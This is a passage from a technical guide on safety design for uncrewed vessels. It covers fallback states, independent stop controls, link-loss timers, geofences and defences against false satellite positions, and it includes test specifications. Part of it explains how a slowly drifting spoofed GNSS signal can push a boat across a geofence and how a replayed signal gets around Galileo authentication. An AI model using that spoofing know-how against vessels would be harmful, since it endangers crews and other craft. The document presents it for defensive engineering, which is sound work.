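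| The engine or steering has failed and the boat cannot anchor | Drift with lights, sound signals and radio warnings, and call for a tow | The boat reaches water where it can anchor, or the tow arrives |

The software should check the last two rows first, because a boat without an engine cannot carry out the responses in the others. It also has to repeat the checks while the boat is in a fallback state. For example, if the engine fails while the boat is holding position, the boat should anchor or drift.

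Holding position requires thrust and a reliable position fix. If the GNSS position is doubtful, the boat can keep its bow to the sea at low speed instead. Holding position also uses fuel, so a boat with 200 litres left and an engine that burns four litres an hour can hold for 50 hours. After a security incident, paragraph 12.6 of the code calls for a vessel to remain in its fallback state until secure communications return, however long that takes.

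Some vessels can't hold position. *Stranding Risk for Underactuated Vessels in Complex Ocean Currents* (2023) concerns craft that can reach a destination with only 0.1 metres per second of propulsion by riding currents of up to 2 metres per second. Such a craft has no useful way of stopping in a current 20 times its own speed, so its route has to keep it far enough from land to avoid stranding.

The 15-metre limit for anchoring assumes 75 metres of chain and rope, let out at five metres for each metre of depth. The check for cables matters especially for a survey boat, which may be directly above the pipeline it is inspecting. Under paragraph 23.2.5 of the code, the vessel or a remote operator should be able to activate the anchoring arrangements during fallback states and emergencies. Under paragraph 24.2.5, machinery should support the fallback states and tolerate a lost connection. An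 engine controller that shuts down when it loses contact with shore would fail this requirement.

British rules for smaller craft are more specific in places. *The Workboat Code Edition 3* has applied to new workboats since 13 December 2023. According to Riviera's *Updated workboat code provides guidance on remotely operated vessels*, a remotely operated boat must have either an anchor system or a certified dynamic positioning system, which uses computer-controlled thrusters to hold the boat in place. Dynamic positioning stops working when the boat loses power, so the survey boat should carry an anchor as well.

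*A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes much simpler logic on the CEnduro, an experimental British boat. When the boat loses contact, it continues its mission if its camera system detects nothing, and otherwise stops and waits for contact to return. This is easy to test, but the system can also detect nothing because of fog or a dirty lens, or because the software missed a kayak. And when the camera detects a ship, the boat may stop in the ship's path.

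Losing contact is normal for underwater vehicles, so a fault, a low battery or an overdue mission usually triggers the fallback, which is typically to surface. A weight held by an electromagnet is a good way to start the ascent, because it drops and lets the vehicle float up even if all power fails. A vehicle rising at one metre per second from 3,000 metres takes 50 minutes and drifts about 770 metres in a half-knot current. It can also come up under a ship, so if the fault allows, it should wait below the depth of any hull until its support ship reports that the surface is clear.

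A fallback state may still be dangerous. Road engineers call the equivalent a minimal risk condition, which *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) distinguishes from a safe state because its risk may still exceed what people accept. The IMO is stricter, saying that a fallback state should not result in an intolerable risk. If the vessel cannot enter or stay in a fallback state, it should raise an alert and the owner should activate a contingency plan, such as sending a tug.

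### Starting again

*Automated vehicles* (2026) reports that road standards give little guidance on how a vehicle should leave its minimal risk condition, and largely let the manufacturer decide. The MASS Code includes recovery in the predefined response but does not specify the steps.

When contact returns, the survey boat should first send its position, its faults and the reason it stopped. It should discard any old orders still queued. An operator then checks the surroundings and sends a new order to resume. If the boat resumed automatically whenever the link returned, an unreliable link could make it stop and start repeatedly in the middle of a channel.

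A propulsion stop needs a firmer lock to prevent the engine from being restarted remotely. The Maritime Executive reports that in the towing accident of 23 June 2025, the towed boat accelerated after someone sent "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". Paragraph 24.2.7 of the code calls for measures to prevent remote or autonomous activation while authorised people on board are operating or servicing machinery. That wording may not cover a towing crew, who are on another boat, but a lock that only someone at the scene can release would protect them.

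### An override that does not depend on the autonomy software

Under section 16.5 of the code, an override should be simple, fast and independent of the system it controls. Simplicity and speed are of little use without independence, because a stop order sent through a frozen autonomy computer will reach the vessel but won't stop the engine.

The NTSB reports that the container ship MSC Michigan VII went through Charleston harbour at a high speed that its crew could not control. The authorities cleared traffic from the channel and the Ravenel Bridge, and the crew eventually regained control of the engines and anchored. The wake damaged vessels and waterfront facilities, and two people on a recreational boat were injured. On an uncrewed ship, nobody could have gone to the engine room, so the stop order needs a separate way to cut off the fuel.

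The Simplex architecture, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains, is the usual way to combine complex software with a dependable stop. A controller too complex to verify fully runs the system, and a monitor switches control to a simpler backup if it detects that the system is about to violate a safety limit. On aircraft with automatic ground-collision avoidance, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre of rolling and pulling up. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) adds that the monitor can switch back once the system is safe and stable. No single manoeuvre is always right at sea, so a vessel's backup has to choose from something like the fallback table, which makes it harder to verify.

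Arnaoot (2025), in *Navigating the Uncharted Waters*, proposes a backup processor for autonomous ships that monitors the main one. If the main processor stops sending data at the required rate, or sends dangerous orders to the rudder or engine, the backup disconnects the main processor's power, takes over, steers for the nearest safe pickup point and informs the control station. The backup has its own power supply and communication channel and sits behind a physical barrier. The owner can update the main software remotely, but the backup only through a port on the device itself.

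This last rule is worth adopting because an intruder who gets in over the network cannot rewrite the backup. However, the owner cannot fix a fault in the backup until the vessel returns, so the backup's software should be small enough to test thoroughly before departure. The backup does not protect against all unauthorised access, although Arnaoot suggests it does. If an intruder sends the ship along a safe route to the wrong port, its course and speed may look normal. After a suspected intrusion, a person should decide whether to reconnect the main processor, because restarting altered software gives the intruder another chance. Arnaoot instead lets the backup reconnect the processor once it works properly again.

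What the safety controller must not share with the autonomy software is at least as important as what it does.

| Shared part | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Power supply | One electrical fault stops both |
| Position receiver | One false signal misleads both |
| Cameras and recognition software | Both miss the same kayak |
| Update channel | One intrusion changes both |
| Radio link | Jamming the main link also blocks the stop order |
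| Connection to engine and rudder | A frozen computer blocks the safety controller's orders |

The third row is easy to get wrong because two copies of a machine-learned recognition system protect against a computer failure, but both will miss the same objects. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes this point about design faults in learned components and recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. On the survey boat, the autonomy software might use cameras while the safety controller applies fixed rules to radar and depth-sounder readings.

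Complete separation is hard to achieve on a small craft. In *Design and Experimental Validation of an Autonomous USV for Sensor Fusion-Based Navigation* (2025), Cohen-Salmon and Klein describe MARVEL, a research boat they built at the University of Haifa. It has an emergency motor shutdown, a backup radio link and a handheld controller for manual override. Its propulsion and electronics have separate circuits, but one battery feeds both, and a single autopilot drives the thrusters. That is reasonable for a portable boat that its owners can see, but not for a vessel out of sight. Even on a large ship, the two controllers usually move the same rudder, which is why paragraph 7.9 of the code also calls for designers to consider events that affect several systems at once.

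### A stop button that nobody used in time

On 7 August 2024, the VICAR 602, an autonomous vessel about 16 feet long, hit a 27-foot rowing scull during a test on the Patapsco River in Baltimore. The rower had jumped into the river moments earlier, and the scull was a total loss. The test required the vessel's anti-collision system to be off, according to Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull*, and a reduced crew was observing from a separate boat just north of the site. The vessel had a working emergency stop, but nobody used it until after the impact.

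So the stop equipment did not fail. With the anti-collision system off, avoiding a collision depended on someone in the other boat noticing the scull, realising that the VICAR 602 would not turn, and reacting in time. Before testers switch off an automatic protection, they should assign one person only to keep watch with a hand on the stop. They should also keep bystanders out of the area and leave a simple automatic stop running on the independent controller.

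Even a simple automatic stop has to act early. In Arnaoot's example, two boats approach head-on at 10 metres per second each, and a laser sensor detects the other boat at 100 metres. They would meet in five seconds, which he halves to 2.5 as a safety margin. He allows 0.4 seconds for two sensor sweeps, half a second each for the mechanical and engine responses, and one second for the emergency stop, for a total of 2.4 seconds. But he also assumes that the boat stops within 10 metres, which would take two seconds of steady braking rather than one. That raises the total to 3.4 seconds, more than the 2.5 available. If the boat slowed to 7 metres per second and braked equally hard, while the other boat kept its speed, it would need 2.8 seconds and have 2.9 seconds available. Arnaoot calls the example oversimplified, and few boats can brake that hard, so a real boat would need more room.

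People in a remote operations centre will often react more slowly than an observer on the scene. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments on inland vessels that suggest takeover times of more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. At 10 knots, a boat covers 103 metres in 20 seconds. A survey on conventional merchant ships suggests that takeover takes minutes, partly because people have to walk to the controls. In another study the paper cites, operators did worse with three vessels than with one, and the outcome depended on whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond.

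Christensen and colleagues built a system to fill this gap. When a fast detector detects an unusual scene, a vision-language model, which is an AI model that interprets images and text, either picks a cautious manoeuvre from a set of paths already checked to lie on open water or holds position. The operator can override it at once with a joystick. The system is meant to recognise hazards by their meaning, such as a flag that signals divers below. In tests on 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under 10 seconds kept most of the scene understanding of slower ones. In scenes with a fire, the system kept the boat farther away than rules based only on geometry did. The full system also worked on the water in a harbour run.

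That evidence is promising but comes from a small set of scenes and one vessel. A model that runs in a distant data centre is also unavailable when the link fails. Such a system should be part of the autonomy software, and the safety controller should be able to overrule it.

### How long to wait before declaring contact lost

The centre can send the boat a short authenticated message, called a heartbeat, every second so that the boat can detect a lost link. The boat restarts a timer each time one arrives, and enters a fallback state if the timer runs out. Each heartbeat should include the number of the last report the centre received from the boat, so that the boat can tell whether its reports are getting through. Otherwise it could keep receiving orders from an operator whose screen froze a minute ago. Heartbeats are sent by a computer and do not prove that anyone is watching. The centre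 therefore also needs an alarm that the operator must reset every few minutes, like those on many ships' bridges.

A short timer limits how far the boat travels without supervision, but causes more false stops. Suppose the link has 100 gaps a day, averaging eight seconds each, and the share of gaps longer than T seconds is e^(−T/8), a common model for random durations.

| Timer | Distance covered at 10 knots | Expected false stops |
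|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 51 metres | 29 a day |
| 30 seconds | 154 metres | 2.4 a day |
| 60 seconds | 309 metres | One every 18 days |

Real gaps in contact cluster in bad weather and some last far longer than others, so the owner should set the stop timer using the boat's own link records. A false stop in open water wastes a few minutes, but one in a channel may put the boat in front of a ferry. Operators who see 29 false stops a day may also switch the timer off.

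Slowing down first gives a better result than any single timer in the table. If the boat drops to four knots after 10 seconds and holds position after 60, it covers about 154 metres before holding, ignoring the time it takes to slow down. It would cover the same distance at full speed with a 30-second timer, but slowing down first means it makes a full stop only once every 18 days.

The timer should also change with the surroundings. If the boat needs 60 metres to stop from 10 knots, it can wait 37 seconds before braking with 250 metres of clear water ahead, but less than eight seconds with 100 metres. At four knots it needs only about 10 metres to stop if it brakes equally hard, so it can wait about 44 seconds with the same 100 metres clear.

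No timer setting makes up for a long outage. In August 2025 a global outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, left two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats floating off California and halted a test for almost an hour. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report, bases its account of the Navy's connection problems on internal Navy documents and a person familiar with the matter. The Navy and SpaceX did not respond to Reuters. The report mentions no damage and does not describe what the boats' software did. If the boats drifted at 1.5 knots, they would have moved almost 1.5 nautical miles in that time, far enough to put the survey boat on its shoal.

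The Navy had warnings before the August outage. During tests with several boats and aerial drones in April 2025, Starlink had trouble handling the amount of data. In a safety report, the Navy noted Starlink's "limitations under multiple-vehicle load" and also faulted radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat. Intermittent connection problems disrupted more tests in the weeks before the outage. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Reuters that the benefits of a cheap and widely available service outweigh the risk of an outage. He may be right, as long as each boat has a good fallback and another way to receive a stop order.

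The MASS Code does not apply to naval boats, but its provisions fit both problems. Under the code, connectivity should remain at full capacity after any single failure. When capacity does fall, important data should take priority, so a stop order would go ahead of video. Britain's workboat code requires a backup communications system. According to Riviera, the backup must at least let operators locate the vessel, receive critical alarms, put the vessel into a safe state and switch on its emergency lights. These tasks need little data, so a slow service is enough, but it should not depend on the same satellites as the main link.

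An outage across a fleet of 24 boats may put them all into a fallback state at the same moment, so they need enough space between them. Operators should then release them from that state one at a time.

### A specification and its tests

The IMO expects a ship's test plan to cover fallback states and the response to faults, and says simulation should not replace full-scale tests. The following requirements would suit the survey boat, though the time limits are illustrative. Testers should work in clear water with a safety boat nearby.

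| Requirement | Test | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind of shutdown has its own order | Send each order in turn, simulating permanent disablement | Only the intended effect follows, and the boat reports which order it carried out |
| The override is independent | Freeze the autonomy computer at full speed, then repeat with its power off | The engine and rudder obey the override within two seconds |
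| The safety controller shares no critical part | Disable the main power supply, position receiver, cameras and radio, one at a time | The safety controller still brings the boat to a fallback state |
| Updates to the safety controller need a cable | Send a correctly signed update over every radio link | The controller refuses it |
| An automatic stop remains active during tests | Switch off the main anti-collision system and put a floating dummy ahead, with operators told not to react | The boat stops before it reaches the dummy |
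| The boat detects lost contact | Block the link in both directions, then in each direction alone | The boat slows after 10 seconds and holds position after 60, every time |
| A stop order has a second route | Disconnect the main satellite service | The order arrives by the other route within 30 seconds |
| The boat chooses a suitable fallback | Simulate engine failure in shallow water, in deep water and above a charted cable | It anchors only in the first case |
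| The anchor works without the engine | Release it with main power off, in the strongest approved wind | The boat stays within its anchoring circle for six hours |
| The boat can ignore a compromised centre | Cut off Centre A while its keys are still valid, then send orders from A and B | The boat refuses A's orders and accepts those of B, the approved alternative |
| Recovery needs a person | Restore contact for five seconds, then permanently | The boat stays in its fallback state until an operator releases it |
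| A propulsion stop stays locked | Send signed throttle orders after the stop | The engine stays off until someone at the scene releases the lock |

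## How can a vessel be kept inside permitted waters?

A stop order depends on somebody noticing that the boat is heading into water it should not enter. A geofence is a set of zones intended for cases where nobody notices. A keep-in zone surrounds the water where the boat may work, such as a bay it has permission to survey. A keep-out zone surrounds water it must not enter, such as a bathing beach or a naval exercise area.

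### Zones, corners and crossings

Software stores a zone as a list of corners in latitude and longitude, or as a centre and a radius for a circular zone. A file that lists corners also has to specify how to join them. At 60 degrees north, a 100-kilometre edge that runs due east lies up to 340 metres from the shortest line between the same two corners. Two programs that join the corners differently could therefore get different results for whether a boat is inside. With 10-kilometre edges, the gap is about three metres.

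The usual test for whether a point lies inside a polygon is the odd-even rule, which Pelikán sets out in *Planar test point × polygon* (2017). A program draws a line from the point in any direction and counts the polygon edges that the line crosses. The point is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even. For example, an L-shaped survey area might have corners at (0, 0), (1000, 0), (1000, 800), (600, 800), (600, 400) and (0, 400), in metres east and north of a buoy. From a boat at (300, 200), a line due east crosses only the edge at 1,000 metres, so the boat is inside. From (300, 600), the line crosses the edges at 600 and 1,000 metres, so the boat is outside, in the missing part of the L. A program that checked only the largest and smallest coordinates would wrongly place the second position inside the area.

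The rule needs care when the line passes exactly through a corner. Each corner belongs to two edges, so the program may count the crossing twice, as a comment in Elphel's open-source *polygon_test_point_inside.cpp* warns. One fix is to count an edge only if one end lies north of the line and the other lies on the line or south of it.

By the time this test returns "outside", it is too late to stop, so the software also extends the boat's present course and finds where it first meets an edge. A boat at (300, 200) going north at 12 knots, or 6.2 metres per second, reaches the edge 200 metres ahead in 32 seconds. If it goes east, it has 700 metres and 113 seconds. The program should test the whole line ahead, not just points along it. With one check a second, a boat at 12 knots could cross a five-metre keep-out strip around a floating pipeline without ever registering as inside it.

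### How far from the line the boat must act

The boat needs enough room to stop, and the margin is the sum of four distances:

margin = (speed × delay) + stopping distance + position error + drift

A light boat travelling at 12 knots, whose engine responds two seconds after the computer detects a problem, covers about 12 metres before it begins to slow and another 60 metres before it stops. Its measured position may be wrong by 10 metres. A one-knot current carries it about 20 metres in the 40 seconds it needs to react, stop and start holding its place. These distances total about 102 metres, so the boat must start reacting at least that far from the boundary of its permitted waters.

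Speed matters most, because stopping distance grows with its square. If the boat brakes equally hard and the last two terms stay the same, the margin is about 51 metres at 6 knots and 295 metres at 24 knots. In a channel 200 metres wide, a boat that kept 102 metres from both sides would have no permitted water left. At 6 knots it would have a corridor 98 metres wide. A designer can recover more room by applying the first two terms only to the boat's speed towards the line, which is small when it runs parallel to the bank. But the main case to plan for is then the rudder jamming hard over.

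The margin is measured from the satellite antenna, so the designer must also add the distance from the antenna to the farthest part of the hull. On a survey boat that may be four metres. On a 225-metre ship with its antenna near the stern, the bow could be 200 metres over the line before the computer registered a crossing.

### A working fence for small boats

ArduPilot is an open-source autopilot that runs on boats through its Rover software. According to ArduPilot's *Inclusion and Exclusion Fences*, an owner can draw polygons with up to 70 points, add circles, and make each one a keep-in or keep-out zone. ArduPilot's *Fences* describes a setting for how far the vehicle must stay from the boundary. The software also uses this distance when it plans a path around obstacles. If the vehicle crosses the boundary in any driving mode, including manual, the autopilot declares a breach and carries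 out the response the owner has chosen.

If two keep-in zones overlap, the boat may by default use only the area they share, so unless this setting is changed, an owner who draws two adjoining bays may find that the boat can work in neither. If an operator overrides the fence, the software creates a backup fence 20 metres beyond the first. At 12 knots the light boat covers that distance in just over three seconds, and it needs 60 metres to stop. The backup is useful at walking pace, but a faster boat needs one set at its own stopping distance.

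The fence also depends on GPS. Rover will not arm until it has a satellite position. If the navigation software can no longer estimate its position reliably during an autonomous run, the boat switches to a hold mode. That is sound on land, but a boat needs one of the fallbacks that work without a position.

An operator can turn the geofence off with a switch on the handheld transmitter or a single message from the control station. This is convenient for a hobbyist on a lake, but on an uncrewed vessel in a harbour it would let operators disable the fence that is supposed to catch their mistakes. If the link accepted unsigned messages, a stranger could disable it too.

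### Where the fence sits, and who may change it

A planning program ashore can reject a route that crosses a keep-out zone, which catches honest mistakes early. It can't stop an intruder who sends orders from elsewhere, or autonomy software that leaves the route to avoid a fishing net. The main check should therefore run on the independent safety controller, between every source of orders and the rudder and engine, so that it applies to both a joystick ashore and the software on board.

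Section 8.3 of the MASS Code comes close to this. It includes the area of operation in the vessel's envelope, and it says the design documents for each system should describe that system's geographical boundaries, which are among the limits the system should be able to check for itself. But IMO sets no margin and does not require software that prevents a crossing. The owner should also put the boundary in the envelope of the whole vessel. If it appears only among one system's limits, crossing it may count as a degraded state, in which the vessel carries on, rather than a reason to enter a fallback state.

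Changing a boundary should require stricter permission than steering. A workable arrangement has two layers. The outer boundary encloses all the water where the owner is licensed to operate, and can be changed only through a cable at the berth. Inside it, the owner can send zones over the radio link, signed with keys that the navigation consoles do not hold. Widening a keep-in zone or deleting a keep-out zone should need two signatures. Adding a restriction can also be dangerous, because an intruder could draw a keep-out zone across the harbour mouth and trap the boat outside, or draw one over the boat's current position. The boat should reject any new zone that leaves it without a permitted way out, and request instructions from the operator.

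The boat must also receive the complete set of zones. QGroundControl's *GeoFenceManager.cc*, part of a widely used control-station program, rejects a polygon if the stated number of corners changes partway through the list. In the forum post *How to upload a complex fence (multiple polygons)*, Blank (2025) described sending one polygon to an ArduPilot drone successfully but failing with several, because listing the points one after another did not work. The centre should sign the complete set of zones as one file with a version number. The boat should switch from the old set to the new one in a single step and send back a hash of what it has stored.

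Temporary zones are harder to enforce. A coastguard that closes an area for a rescue usually broadcasts the corners as text, which a crew reads and plots. The text carries no proof of origin, so an uncrewed boat should not act on it directly. Someone at the centre can check the warning, turn it into a zone with a start and an end time, and sign it. The zone then expires without anybody having to send a cancellation. A boat that has been out of contact will miss new zones, so it may enter busy waters only if its list of temporary zones is less than, say, a day old, much as consoles rely on short-lived certificates. With an older list, it stays in quieter water, where closures are rare.

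### When avoiding a collision means crossing the line

Suppose the survey boat can avoid a ferry only by crossing its boundary. Under paragraph 8.1.1 of the code, an autonomous ship has no privilege over conventional ships, so the ferry does not have to give way because of the geofence. ArduPilot's boats can use the same software to avoid both obstacles and fences. The software finds a path clear of both if one exists, but the designer must decide what the boat does if there is none.

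Whether a vessel should cross a boundary to avoid a collision depends on why the boundary is there. If it marks the edge of a survey permit, crossing it by 50 metres harms nobody, so the vessel should cross, report it and come back. If it marks a bathing beach, the vessel should stop or turn the other way. The choice is less clear at a shoal, since running onto mud at three knots is better than hitting a ferry with 200 people on board. Each zone therefore needs a label describing the harm that crossing would cause, and the software should choose the path with the least expected harm. In most cases the vessel should slow down first, because this gives it more time without crossing a boundary.

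With this exception, anyone who can make the boat detect a ferry that isn't there, for instance by broadcasting a false AIS message, can force it across a line. The boat should cross only for an object that its own radar or cameras have detected, and only by a limited distance.

### A boat that is wrong about where it is

False position data is the main weakness of every geofence. For example, the light boat might be holding its place 102 metres west of a boundary when someone starts transmitting imitation satellite signals. The signals match the real ones at first, then shift the false position west by half a metre per second. The boat's computer registers a westward drift and corrects it by moving east. After about three and a half minutes, the boat crosses the boundary. After ten minutes, the false position is 300 metres out and the boat is almost 200 metres outside its zone, while the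 display ashore shows that it has not moved.

Half a metre per second is about one knot, the speed of an ordinary current, so nothing in the satellite data looks unusual. At that speed, it takes 20 seconds to use up the 10 metres that the margin allows for position error. A wider margin only delays the crossing.

Most of the interference researchers have measured at sea is much cruder. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, examined AIS reports from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They flagged ships that appeared on land, moved faster than 60 knots or strayed more than 5 kilometres from their predicted track, and looked for places where many ships did so at once. They found 31 persistent areas of abnormal positions, 22 with strong evidence of spoofing. Independent reports support 13 of those. Some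 ships appeared to sail in perfect circles, and others appeared to jump to an airport in Jordan.

Half of the episodes lasted less than 40 minutes and about 85% less than two hours. The study excluded anything under 30 minutes, so brief interference is more common than these figures suggest. Its method also cannot detect a shift of less than 5 kilometres, so it would miss the slow drift that defeats a geofence and cannot show how often that happens.

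*SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) found similar patterns around Kaliningrad, St Petersburg, Murmansk, Haifa and the Russian Black Sea coast from mid-December 2025 to early February 2026. Near St Petersburg, ships' reported positions typically jumped about 50 kilometres. Some jumped only about 10 kilometres and stayed at sea, which is more dangerous because the false position is believable. The paper's filters also flagged ships around Amsterdam, where faulty data are a more likely explanation, and the paper cautions that AIS data alone cannot prove spoofing.

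Interference also occurs outside war zones. Raymaker and colleagues report that the reported positions of almost 200 vessels in the Gulf of Mexico jumped at the same moment on 31 December 2024. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes an incident involving seven ships approaching Long Beach on the night of 29 January 2026.

Measurements made on board better show the interference a boat's receiver encounters. Between 23 June and 14 October 2025, the monitoring company GPSPATRON kept a sensor on a vessel that sailed regularly from Gdańsk, according to GPS World's *New GNSS interference report released*. In the worst period, satellite positioning was available 83.5% of the time, a loss of four hours a day. *New Baltic study finds spoofing surge near Kaliningrad* reports that the sensor also recorded more than four days of spoofing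 across June and July. In the strongest events, someone forged GPS signals while jamming the Russian, European and Chinese systems, which left receivers with only the false signal to follow.

### Has interference wrecked a ship?

The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah in May 2025 and stayed there for more than five weeks. Raymaker and colleagues attribute the grounding to spoofing. Shortly before, the ship's reported track had jumped onto a straight line. False tracks from other ships that January had the same latitude to five decimal places, or about a metre, so a common source is very likely. gCaptain reports that the UK's maritime security office received several accounts of interference in the Red Sea the day before the grounding.

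This is good evidence that the ship received false signals, but weaker evidence that they caused the grounding, since a crew can also navigate by radar, depth sounder and sight. The attribution comes from ship-tracking analysts and academics, not an official accident investigation. The same caution applies to the bulk carrier Meghna Princess, which hit a rock near the Russian port of Ust-Luga in December 2024. The Maritime Executive's *GPS Jamming Sent Bangladeshi Bulker Aground in Baltic* (2025) relays Bangladeshi media reports that blame jamming.

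Australian investigators have documented a near grounding in which a fault, not an attack, produced false GPS positions. On 4 May 2022, one of three GPS units on the 225-metre bulk carrier Rosco Poplar began to give wrong positions, probably because of its antenna. gCaptain's *Near Grounding Incident in Great Barrier Reef Attributed to GPS Malfunction* reports that the error reached the electronic chart, the radars and the AIS together, and that the ship came within 200 metres of Bond Reef. A grounding alert appeared ashore, but the traffic operator judged it to be erroneous, according to ATSB's *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef*, and the crew got no timely warning. The other two GPS units did not help because the faulty one fed every display.

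### Defences against a false position

Several receivers are useful only if software compares them, and even then they can all accept the same forgery. Placing the antennas apart helps reveal it. If one is at the bow and the other ten metres aft, genuine signals give positions ten metres apart, while a single forging transmitter usually makes both receivers compute the same position. Winkel and colleagues use the same effect on a larger scale, where ships spread over 10 kilometres of sea suddenly report positions within about 10 metres of each other. The check is inexpensive, but on a very small boat the gap between the antennas is no larger than the receivers' normal error.

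Galileo, the European satellite system, has offered signed navigation messages since July 2025. A satellite sends a message with an authentication code and releases the key for that code 30 seconds later, which is too late for a forger to use it, provided the receiver's own clock is roughly right. A digital signature authenticates the chain of keys. However, the scheme doesn't authenticate the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its position. Somebody who records the genuine signal and rebroadcasts it a microsecond late adds 300 metres to the measured distance to that satellite. The Baltic measurements point to a simpler attack, which is to jam Galileo and leave forged GPS as the only signal available. A boat that then accepts the unsigned signal gets no protection from the signed one, so it should treat the loss of Galileo as a warning.

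Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation and need no outside signal, but their errors grow quickly. A constant error b in measured acceleration gives a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. If a cheap sensor is wrong by a thousandth of gravity, the boat's estimated position is off by 18 metres after a minute and almost 1.8 kilometres after ten. A sensor a hundred times better is off by 18 metres after ten minutes, ignoring its other errors. Inertial sensors alone can bridge a short gap in the position signal or expose a sudden jump in it.

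A Doppler log detects the slow drift much better because it measures speed over the ground, by bouncing sound off the seabed. If it is accurate to 1%, its error at 12 knots is about 0.06 metres per second, so a false drift of 0.5 metres per second stands out within seconds. An ordinary log measures speed through the water and cannot do this, because a current would produce the same discrepancy. However, small Doppler logs cannot reach the seabed in deep water, and an attacker who shifted the position by only 0.05 metres per second would stay below the log's error and still move the boat 180 metres in an hour. MARVEL, the research boat that Cohen-Salmon and Klein built, is a good platform for measuring such errors in real waves because it carries two Doppler logs, two electromagnetic speed logs and several inertial units, with precise satellite positioning as the reference.

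To catch a very slow drift, the boat has to compare its position with something fixed. Radar can match the coastline to the chart if a coastline is in range. False GNSS can corrupt the radar display as well as the chart, the AIS and the autopilot (GeoGarage, 2026), so the program must use the radar's raw distances and bearings. Depth matching compares soundings with the charted seabed and is more accurate where the seabed is steeper. If the depth is uncertain by half a metre, a slope of 1 in 50 fixes the position to within 25 metres in the direction of the slope. On a slope of 1 in 1,000, the uncertainty is 500 metres, which is too large for a geofence.

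Other defences try to keep a good radio signal. The survey company Fugro has begun fitting antennas and software that filter out jamming, after interference in the Gulf repeatedly stopped its vessels from working. Its chief executive told Reuters that the equipment "makes a difference already", according to MarineLink's *Fugro Arms Survey Fleet Against GPS Jamming After $28M Earnings Hit* (2026), but gave no measurements. The British government wants the IMO to approve eLoran, a system of land-based transmitters, as a position source for ships' navigation systems, according to *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) from RNTF, which campaigns for backups to GPS. eLoran helps only within range of its transmitters, and few coasts have them.

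For the survey boat, a Doppler log, two separated antennas and radar matching are probably the best value. The geofence's margin should also widen as the boat's position becomes less certain. The navigation software can continuously estimate its position error and use that estimate in the margin instead of the fixed 10 metres. Without GNSS, and with a Doppler log accurate to 1%, the error grows by 10 metres for every kilometre travelled. After two hours at four knots it reaches about 150 metres, and the permitted area shrinks accordingly. Once that area is too small, the boat enters a fallback state that does not depend on GNSS, so it stops because its position is too uncertain, before it can stray.

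### Under water

An underwater vehicle's zones have depth limits as well as horizontal boundaries, for example to keep it above a wellhead and below the hulls of passing ships. The vehicle cannot receive GNSS signals underwater, so it takes a satellite fix at the surface and then estimates its position from movements measured by a Doppler log and inertial sensors. If the error is 1% of the distance travelled, the estimate is off by 100 metres after 10 kilometres, compared with 10 metres for a system with a 0.1% error.

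The vehicle's navigation is worst during the descent. In 3,000 metres of water, its velocity log cannot reach the seabed for most of the way down, and a half-knot current can carry the vehicle about 770 metres sideways. The same can happen on the way up. A support ship can correct for this drift by using sound to measure the vehicle's range and bearing. If the error is 0.5% of the range, the position is accurate to 15 metres at a range of 3,000 metres. But the ship adds this measurement to its own GNSS position, so anyone who spoofs the ship's GNSS signal also misleads the vehicle.

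The fence also has to allow for the ascent. To surface inside its zone even after a failure, the vehicle has to work at least 770 metres plus its navigation error from the edge in that current. At the surface, it should check the first satellite fix against its own position estimate. If the fix lies 2 kilometres from an estimate with an error of 100 metres, the fix is more likely to be false than the estimate, and the vehicle should wait for its support ship to confirm it.

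### A specification and its tests

These requirements suit the light boat with the 102-metre margin. Transmitting false satellite signals is illegal in most countries, so testers should feed them into the receiver by cable and use a second receiver, on the real signal, to record the boat's true track. When the test boat is under way, a safety boat should stand by.

| Requirement | Test | Pass |
|---|---|---|
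| Zones arrive whole | Send a signed set of five zones, then resend it with one corner missing | The boat returns the right hash for the first set and keeps it when the second arrives |
| The inside test is right | Run a million random points, and every corner, through the boat's software and an independent program | The two agree on every point more than a metre from an edge |
| The boat stays inside | Steer at the line at 12 knots, head-on and at 30 degrees, with a one-knot current pushing outwards | No part of the hull crosses in 30 runs |
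| The fence applies to every sender | Repeat by joystick, by autonomy software, and with the autonomy computer frozen | The result is the same |
| One key cannot widen a zone | Send a wider zone signed with a navigation key, then with only one of the two zone keys | The boat refuses both |
| A new zone cannot trap the boat | Send a signed keep-out zone that surrounds it | The boat refuses the zone and alerts the operator |
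| Old lists limit the boat | Send no temporary zones for 25 hours, then order the boat into a busy channel | The boat stays out and reports why |
| Avoiding a collision takes account of harm | Simulate a ferry on radar beside a permit line, then beside a bathing beach | The boat crosses only the permit line, by less than 50 metres, and returns |
| The boat detects a slow false drift | Shift the GNSS position by 0.5 metres per second | It raises an alarm within 20 seconds and never leaves the true zone |
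| The boat detects a single faulty receiver | Move the output of one receiver by 200 metres | The boat stops using it and reports the fault |
| The margin grows with doubt | Cut off GNSS for two hours while the boat works at four knots | The true error never exceeds the boat's own estimate, and the boat stays inside |

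## How can others tell what an uncrewed vessel is and who answers for it?

A geofence keeps the survey boat inside its permitted waters, but ferries, yachts and anglers use those waters too. Other skippers cannot tell what the boat will do next, and there is nobody on board to answer a shout. The boat has to be easy to notice and show what it is and whom to call.

### The collision on Lake Erie

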